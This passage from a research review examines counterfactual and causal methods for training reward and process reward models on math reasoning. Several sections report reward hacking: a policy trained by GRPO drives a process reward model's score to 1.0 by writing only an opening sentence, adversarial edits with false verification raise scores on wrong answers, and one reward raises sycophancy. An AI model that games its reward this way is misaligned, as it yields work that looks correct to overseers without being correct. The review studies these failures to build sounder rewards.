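CausalRM did better than the standard model everywhere except on MATH pairs, the harder of the two main sets. After reinforcement learning, it led GoalRM by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. A comparison model trained with the distribution penalty on length averaged 69.3 per cent on GSM8K and MATH pairs and 83.6 per cent on the other five sets. Both averages fall between those of the standard model (67.9 and 83.0) and CausalRM (70.1 and 85.6).

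The gains depend closely on the combination of components. Without the adversary, the two averages were 67.0 and 81.5, both below the standard model's. Removing either KL term or replacing the two vectors with one also put both averages below the standard model's. Of the altered versions, only the one without reconstruction stayed slightly above the standard model.

CausalRM's scores also varied little with length. When preferred math solutions were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the distribution penalty. This comparison has the same weakness as the table with solutions A and B, because each group contains different solutions.

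CausalRM did better on one test than its loss would suggest. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. If they did this independently, a model could get 80 per cent of the training pairs right by choosing the answer with the phrase and guessing when both answers or neither had it. Training should therefore have pushed CausalRM to encode the phrase in c. Yet on test pairs where the phrase was no longer a clue, its accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, compared with a drop of 11.4 points for the standard model. A model with one compressed vector and no adversary lost 4.0 points, so compression seems to account for much of the benefit. It is unclear why compression would discard such a useful clue.

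### Changing only the final answer

Yang and colleagues also ran a test directly relevant to validity, in which they changed only the boxed final answer of a solution. For each kind of edit, they used 100 pairs from each of seven math datasets.

| Edit to the boxed answer | Standard model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer made wrong: score fell | 65.0% | 86.1% |
| Wrong answer made right: score rose | 63.7% | 86.6% |

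They count both changes as correct responses because they treat the final answer as determining the reward. That is reasonable for an outcome reward model with final-answer labels, and CausalRM is clearly more sensitive to the final answer.

If the standard is validity, the second row counts against CausalRM. Suppose a solution to the pens problem reads "12 × 5 = 62, 62 − 2 = 60" and gives 60 as its boxed answer. Changing the box to 58 makes the answer right, but the multiplication is still wrong and the answer no longer follows from the steps. A model that checked the reasoning should not raise the solution's score. CausalRM raised the score in most such cases, and did so more often than the standard model.

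The same row does rule out one shortcut, which is to compare only the boxed answer with the last step. A model that did this would usually lower its score after the edit, because the two no longer match. CausalRM must have some other information about which answer is right, perhaps from working out the problem or from having seen similar ones. The training made it better at recognising right answers but did not teach it to reject the faulty steps that lead to them.

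### Correcting scores by backdoor adjustment

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct the scores of an existing process reward model without retraining it. Their causal graph has a surface feature Z, such as a stock phrase, that influences both the reasoning text X and the label Y that annotators give it. A common cause of this kind is called a confounder. A model trained on the labels estimates

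E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)

Backdoor adjustment changes the weights:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The notation do(X = x) means that someone sets the reasoning to x, rather than observing x where it occurs. The adjusted average weights each value of Z by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with x.

In an invented example, X is whether a step is sound, and Z is whether the phrase "it is clear that" appears. Sound and unsound steps are equally common.

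| | Average label with the phrase | Average label without it | Share of steps with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20% |
| Unsound steps | 0.8 | 0.4 | 90% |

The ordinary averages are 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74 for sound steps and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 for unsound ones. The unsound steps come out ahead because they use the phrase so often. Overall, 55 per cent of steps contain it, so the adjusted averages are

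sound: 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.81

unsound: 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.62

The adjustment restores the right order. If the phrase added the same bonus to every step, the adjustment would just remove that bonus. *CoLD* (2025) similarly estimates how much of a process reward model's score comes from length and subtracts that amount.

The example works because sound and unsound steps each occur both with and without the phrase. A particular text either contains the phrase or doesn't, so the data can't provide the average label for the same text with the other value of Z. Song and colleagues get around this by editing the reward model's internal state:

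1. They train sparse autoencoders on the reward model's layers. These are small networks that break the internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. They label steps that are mathematically wrong but score highly, and look for features whose average activity differs between these steps and all others. A feature needs a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.
3. For each new step, they set the chosen features to a range of values, record the score each time, and average the scores according to how common each value is in the data.

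The result measures how the reward model responds to edits of its own features. It equals the causal effect in the formula only if those features are the confounder and the edited model predicts what annotators would have said, and neither condition is guaranteed.

The weakest part is how features are selected. All the steps in the first group are wrong, while the second group includes the right steps. A feature that responds to errors would therefore pass the test too, and averaging over it would remove information about validity. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with low-scoring wrong steps would avoid this problem. Some features will also pass by chance, because each autoencoder has eight times as many features as the layer has values. For a layer with 4,000 values, about two of the autoencoder's 32,000 features would pass on average even if none were related to the labels.

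Song and colleagues tested the adjustment by using two 7-billion-parameter process reward models to guide three language models through beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Accuracy rose slightly in all 12 combinations of models and datasets. On MATH, the average rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent, with individual gains of 2.0 to 3.6 points. On GSM8K, it rose from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent, with individual gains of 0.3 to 2.9 points. The paper gives no error margins.

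Wrong steps that had scored highly lost only about 0.04 points on average, and other steps barely changed. In one example, the reward model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. An average reduction would still leave that step at about 0.93. In beam search, though, a small change in score can change which solution the search keeps.

Adjusting random features had almost no effect, but this is a fairly weak control because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given step. A better control would use random features that are active as often as the chosen ones. The paper also doesn't state whether the drop of 0.04 was measured on steps other than those used to choose the features.

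### Whether anyone has tested the causal graphs

All three methods assume their causal graphs, and the graphs differ. Song and colleagues treat style as a cause of the reasoning text, although it could equally be a property of the text that annotators react to. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow directly from the surface feature to the label. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a review of the field, treats the prompt as the confounder because it influences both the answers and the preference between them. Srivastava and colleagues also assume the graph for Crome.

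Better accuracy doesn't confirm a causal graph, since a penalty or a compressed representation can help for reasons unrelated to the graph. Veitch and colleagues came closest to a test by using datasets whose causal direction they could infer from how the text and labels arose. The penalty matching that direction generally worked best, which supports the link between graph and penalty but doesn't show which graph fits human preferences or math labels. A direct test of Song and colleagues' graph would give annotators the same reasoning step with and without a stock phrase. If the labels didn't change, the phrase wouldn't be influencing them as the graph assumes.

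*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which ordinary preference data would support causal conclusions. No hidden factor may influence both what people are shown and how they judge it, and every combination of relevant features must occur in the data. The first condition can easily fail when users write their own prompts. A medical expert, for example, may both ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers.

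The second condition matters even when every feature is a real quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated. On test answers where the correlation was negative, accuracy was 64.5 per cent after training without a correlation and 57.8 per cent after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new answers like those in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. The correlation in the full dataset, UltraFeedback, is 0.63.

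Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried an adversary similar to CausalRM's in a dialogue experiment with two groups of users, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The adversary helped when each group had written some prompts of both kinds. When each group had written only its own kind, every model they tested, including the one with the adversary, was right less than 55 per cent of the time on the other kind. The data contained no examples of those preferences. They therefore recommend collecting preferences on answers whose features researchers have deliberately varied, which again requires altered answers.

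## Whether the gains extend to new errors and survive optimisation

Researchers trained text classifiers on deliberately altered examples before anyone tried the idea on reward models. The classifiers did well on the kinds of edit they had seen but often badly on others, and reward models probably have the same problem. Reward models must also withstand optimisation, because training pushes a language model towards whatever raises its score. Researchers have used some counterfactually trained reward models in reinforcement learning, and accuracy mostly rose, but those results don't show whether the reward scores kept tracking accuracy as training went on.

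### Edited reviews and sentence pairs

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to flip the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A worker might change "worst" to "wildest" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. The genre stays the same, so a word like "horror" no longer predicts a bad review.

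A simple linear classifier trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews was right on 85.1 per cent of ordinary test reviews but only 54.3 per cent of edited ones, close to guessing. When half of the 3,400 training reviews were edited, it was right on 83.7 per cent of ordinary test reviews and 87.3 per cent of edited ones. The edits also helped on text from other sources, raising the accuracy of BERT, a larger pretrained model, from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews and from 79.3 to 82.9 per cent on tweets.

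Their other task, natural language inference, is closer to what a reward model does. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise corresponds to the problem and the hypothesis to the solution. Workers edited one sentence at a time to change the correct label.

After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.7 per cent for always choosing the most common label. After training on 8,300 pairs that included the edits, it was right only 44.0 per cent of the time. The edited premises gave the same hypothesis different labels, as crossed pairs do with a solution, so the hypothesis alone became a poor guide to the label. This supports the argument that crossing removes clues found in only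 one of the two texts.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained models on the same 8,300 pairs and tested them on sentences from other kinds of writing. These models did no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. In one test, which added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, they did worse than models trained on just the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradiction. The edited data were also less varied, with about 70 per cent as many distinct two- to four-word sequences.

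### Edits that change too few features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain such failures with a simple linear model. Suppose two features determine a text's label, but every edit changes only one of them. The other feature stays the same when the label flips, so it occurs equally often with both labels, as a surface pattern would, and training reduces its weight to zero. They show that this can be worse than training without edits if the edited feature carries too little of the genuine signal.

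They tested the idea by grouping Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs by kind of edit. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half originals and half edits of a single kind. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each kind of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number word changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
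| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Accuracy was lower than with ordinary data in 11 of the 15 cases where the test used an unfamiliar kind of edit, and the largest loss was 14 points. Replacing phrases transferred best, probably because this broad category overlaps with the others.

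Keeping more ordinary data may prevent most of the harm. In a second experiment, on yes/no questions about a passage, edits made up only 683 of 9,427 training examples. Accuracy on unfamiliar edits was higher than with ordinary data alone in 10 of 12 cases. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the mixture may not be the only reason for the better result.

For reward models, the risk depends on the loss function. Suppose every wrong solution in the training data contains an arithmetic slip, such as 12 × 5 = 62, but handles the discount correctly. With right/wrong labels, correct discount handling appears under both labels, so training reduces its weight, as in Joshi and He's model. With Bradley-Terry pairs, both solutions share that feature and it cancels from the margin, so the pairs neither raise nor lower its weight. This reasoning is exact only when the score is a weighted sum of features,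 which a neural network's score is not.

Process reward models also seem to improve mainly on the kinds of error in their training data. PRISM became better at detecting ordering errors, which were included in the steps added to its training data, but not at detecting false statements. Juneja and colleagues' model missed a kind of error that its generator probably rarely produced.

More varied edits should help. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed, accuracy on other kinds of writing rose. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger, looser changes to reviews, and in some settings these worked better than human edits. For reward models, though, looser edits make it harder to know what caused a change in quality.

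### Synthetic errors and self-correction

Covering the right kinds of error may still not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, researchers trained three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and fix mistakes while solving four-digit multiplication problems and small sudoku puzzles.

Every step was correct in 80 per cent of the training solutions. The rest contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss covered those words and the correct step but not the error, so the models did not learn to write errors. Comparison models learned from correct solutions only.

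The inserted errors closely resembled natural ones. The researchers collected 100 solutions in which each comparison model had made a multiplication error, then sampled 10,000 artificial errors at the same point. At least one sample matched the real error exactly in 95 to 99 per cent of cases.

Even so, the training raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. In sudoku it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third. To find out why, the researchers gave the trained models solutions that stopped just after an error:

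| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Transfer from inserted to natural errors may have been poor because the inserted errors were placed at random, while natural errors occur at steps that are hard for the model. An inserted error can contain the same digits as a natural one but appear in an easier context. The natural errors came from the comparison models, not the models under test, so the results show poor transfer more than an inability to detect their own mistakes.

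Self-correction is in some ways harder than judging, because a solver has to interrupt its own work and then produce the right step. The Qwen model recognised 78 per cent of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40 per cent, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the wrong step. A reward model can also start from a language model different from the solver's, so it will not necessarily rate the same mistakes as plausible.

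But error recognition also fell, and process reward models have to recognise errors. Reward models trained on edited steps therefore need tests on errors that language models make unprompted. Juneja and colleagues' model did better than the alternatives on one such test. A stricter test would compare how well a model detects inserted and natural errors of the same type.

### Padded and reordered solutions

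Other tests measure invariance. Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write solutions to 1,000 math problems and insert an error into half of the solutions. They then edited both halves in ways meant to leave correctness unchanged. One edit added steps that restated earlier results, another reordered steps without breaking their dependencies, and a third added phrases such as "Clearly".

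The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the correctness of the final answer, followed by how much each edit lowered that correlation. A negative drop means the correlation rose.

| Process reward model | Correlation before | Drop: restated steps | Drop: reordered steps | Drop: confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
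| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

The most damaging edit varied between models, so training against one kind of edit may miss another model's main weakness. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores had little relation to correctness even before the edits.

The result for restated steps depends on how the step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues averaged them. If k steps have an average score of r̄ and someone adds m steps with an average of r̄_new, the solution's score changes by

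m / (k + m) · ( r̄_new − r̄ )

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, restating steps can raise it. For example, if four steps average 0.6, adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.7. If the score is instead that of the lowest-scoring step, adding steps cannot raise it. Restated steps raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of solutions, but Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score from the same model.

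Part of the drop for reordered steps may be justified. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3 per cent of the reordered ones invalid. The researchers removed those but did not check most of the other solutions this way, so lower scores would be correct for some of the reordered solutions that remained.

They also tried three ways to detect edited solutions without retraining the reward model, Math-Shepherd. The best took the lower of the reward model's score and a second language model's verdict. It caught 19 per cent of solutions with restated steps and 34 per cent of reordered ones, and falsely flagged 5 to 6 per cent of honest solutions. A length penalty caught 13 and 22 per cent respectively. A check for unusual scores caught none, because the edited solutions scored within the normal range. The first two methods compare the edited solution's score with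 the original's, which a real system would not have.

### Searching for wrong solutions that score higher

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) start from a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and look for edits that make its final answer wrong but raise its score. Their search method, MAP-Elites, tries 45 edits per solution, sorts them into 25 cells (five edit types at five strengths), and keeps the most damaging edit in each.

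With averaged step scores, the search found such an edit for 18 of 107 problems on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It found 44 edits in total, and the largest score increase was 0.294. Most of the edits gave a wrong answer followed by fluent but false verification. When the lowest step score was used instead of the average, the search found only one edit. A control that changed the answer and added empty padding also succeeded, so the false verification wasn't needed, and averaging itself was a large part of the weakness.

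The two researchers then trained the reward model on the edits they had found, using the loss

L = L_clean + (λ / n) Σ max( 0, S(edited) − S(original) + m )

In this form of counterfactual training, S is a solution's score, n is the number of edits, and m, set to 0.1, is the margin by which the original should outscore the edited version. L_clean keeps the model's scores on ordinary solutions from drifting, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

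The most careful version of the experiment used 53 problems for training and 54 for testing. A new search succeeded on 8 of the test problems before training and on 2 to 4 afterwards. The largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The model also became better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. Training on edits found at random or by trying every cell worked at least as well as training on edits from MAP-Elites.

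This shows that the improvement extends to new problems, but leaves open whether it extends to new errors. All 20 training edits were of the false-verification type. The researchers also tried different wording, but it fooled the original model on only 2 of 54 problems, which left almost nothing to improve.

They also prove that fixing a high share of cells does not limit how severe the worst remaining weakness can be. A model could pass the tests in 24 of 25 cells and have its most serious weakness in the last. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, fixing 96 per cent still left a weakness 62 per cent as severe as the original worst. The share does limit how many cells can remain bad, and helps to limit the average weakness. Both limits apply only to the types of edit in the grid and assume that every edit in a fixed cell is harmless, although a search tries only a few.

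A worst-case guarantee needs more information. If the tested edits raise the score by at most ε, every possible edit lies within a distance r of a tested one, and the increase can change by at most L per unit of distance, then no edit can raise the score by more than ε + L·r. Nobody knows L or r for ordinary language. Using rough estimates, Shihab and Afrin got a bound of 0.48 for every set of tests smaller than the full grid. That exceeds the 0.294 they had found before any training, so the bound would be useless in practice.

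### Reinforcement learning against process reward models

Those searches tried a few dozen edits per solution. Reinforcement learning optimises against the reward model much harder. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using a process reward model to provide the reward. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and makes the above-average ones more likely.

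With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. To see what had raised the scores, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition and kept the mathematics the same:

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
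| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43 per cent) of that gain. The rest can't reflect much improvement in the mathematics, because almost all the answers were wrong. It may come from the amount or kind of mathematical content.

In the fixed-edit tests, rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The models differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reward model that is insensitive to rewording on ordinary solutions may not remain so once a language model has been trained to raise its scores. Tests on edited solutions alone could make a reward model look safer than it is.

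Training against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B failed in another way. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so even a perfect detector of invalid steps would not penalise it. Better training on altered steps would therefore not solve this problem, and the reward also has to depend on whether the solution reaches an answer.

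The choice of problems limits what these runs show about accuracy. AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so it might have made little progress even with a perfect reward. A fairer test would use problems the model can already solve sometimes, so that a good reward has correct solutions to reinforce.

### Rewards that are themselves counterfactual tests

Some researchers skip the separate reward model and reward a language model directly for how its reasoning responds to a change. In GC²PO, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, describe, the change is a small disturbance of the model's internal state at the end of each reasoning step. The reward for a step is

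R = S_sta + 0.9 · S_exp

S_sta = average of exp( −‖q − q_m‖² / τ )

S_exp = average of ‖u_m‖² / ( ‖u‖² + ε )

Here u is the internal state and u_m is a disturbed copy. q and q_m are the model's probabilities for each possible final answer before and after the disturbance. τ and ε are constants. S_sta is high when the disturbance barely affects the answer. S_exp is high when the disturbed state stays large, which is meant to discourage empty steps.

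Neither term measures whether the step is right. If a model writes 12 × 5 = 62 and then predicts with near certainty that the customer pays $60, small disturbances won't change that answer and S_sta will be close to 1. The method relies on a separate reward for correct final answers to penalise such cases, but divides that reward among the steps. In a ten-step solution, a correct answer adds 0.1 to each step's reward, while the counterfactual part can add about 1.5.

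Averaged over six sets of math problems, accuracy with the method was still 2.2 to 3.5 points higher than with GRPO and final-answer rewards alone, and 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than with the best competing method. These benchmarks measure only final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more valid.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine rewards based on changes to the written reasoning. The idea is that if the reasoning produces the answer, damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Earlier methods of this type removed steps or inserted mistakes, and rewarded the language model more when its answer depended more on the damaged text.

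Both kinds of reward had bad side effects. With two rewards based on cutting steps, solutions shrank to an average of 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for final-answer rewards. Only 41 and 31 per cent of the steps were informative, down from 52. Yu and colleagues suggest that when the reasoning contains little, the answer is nearly a guess, so any cut can change it and earn a high reward.

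When the reward was based on inserting mistakes, the share of solutions with signs of self-correction fell from 18 to 12 per cent. In a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80 to 31 per cent. A model that notices the inserted mistake and recovers keeps its original answer and so earns less reward. This discourages checking, which the reward should promote.

CRoS changes only the order of the steps. A frozen copy of the language model measures how likely the answer is after the original reasoning and after two scrambled versions:

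F = ℓ(original) − average of ℓ(scrambled)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Among correct solutions to the same problem, those with a higher F get more reward. Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also gave it hints suggesting an answer, and measured how often its reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer.

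| Added to the final-answer reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Influential hints acknowledged | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Nothing | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Cutting steps (Early Answering) | 34.2% | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Cutting steps (CIR) | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Inserting mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Whether the reasoning alone is enough to reach the answer | 43.8% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
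| Scrambling steps (CRoS) | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

Both rewards based on cutting steps made the model less accurate than it was before training. CRoS did not, and it gave the best accuracy, but its lead over the next best reward was 15 problems out of 500. The model trained with CRoS was also the most sycophantic, and on three tests of unanswerable questions it declined to answer less often than the model trained with final-answer rewards alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model which relies more on its reasoning is more likely to carry a bad suggestion through to its answer.

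Whether a solution's steps depend on their order also doesn't show whether the solution is valid. The steps "12 × 5 = 62, 62 − 2 = 60" depend on their order, but both the multiplication and the answer are wrong. A valid solution can price pens and notebooks separately in either order, so scrambling those steps should matter less. CRoS gives its bonus only to solutions with correct answers, which excludes the first example, but a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer can still earn it.

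### Optimisation against counterfactually trained reward models

PRISM and the reward model from Juneja and colleagues, both trained on altered steps, have supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, with gains on some math tests. So has CausalRM. These runs evidently didn't collapse as Tiwari and colleagues' did, but they also used different tasks and language models.

Final accuracy after reinforcement learning doesn't show how far the reward has diverged from accuracy. The reward could rise partly through better solutions and partly through a style that the reward model scores highly, and accuracy would reflect only the better solutions. Counterfactually trained reward models have been used in reinforcement learning, but apparently not in a test designed to detect this gap. The results for Crome and for the models trained on corrupted proofs come from ranking or choosing among finished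 answers, which optimises less strongly against the reward model's scores than reinforcement learning does.

Shihab and Afrin's new search, run after the reward model had trained on edited solutions, comes closest to such a test because it could respond to the model's new scores. However, the search could only combine a few types of edit, whereas a language model in training can produce other types.

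A direct comparison would train the same language model twice, once against an ordinary reward model and once against a counterfactually trained one, with the same algorithm and problems. Researchers would record reward and accuracy throughout, then reword the final solutions as Tiwari and colleagues did. They would also need people to mark the first error in a sample of high-scoring solutions. If the counterfactual training had worked, the highest-scoring solutions late in its run would contain fewer invalid steps than those from the run with the ordinary reward model, and their scores would fall less after rewording.
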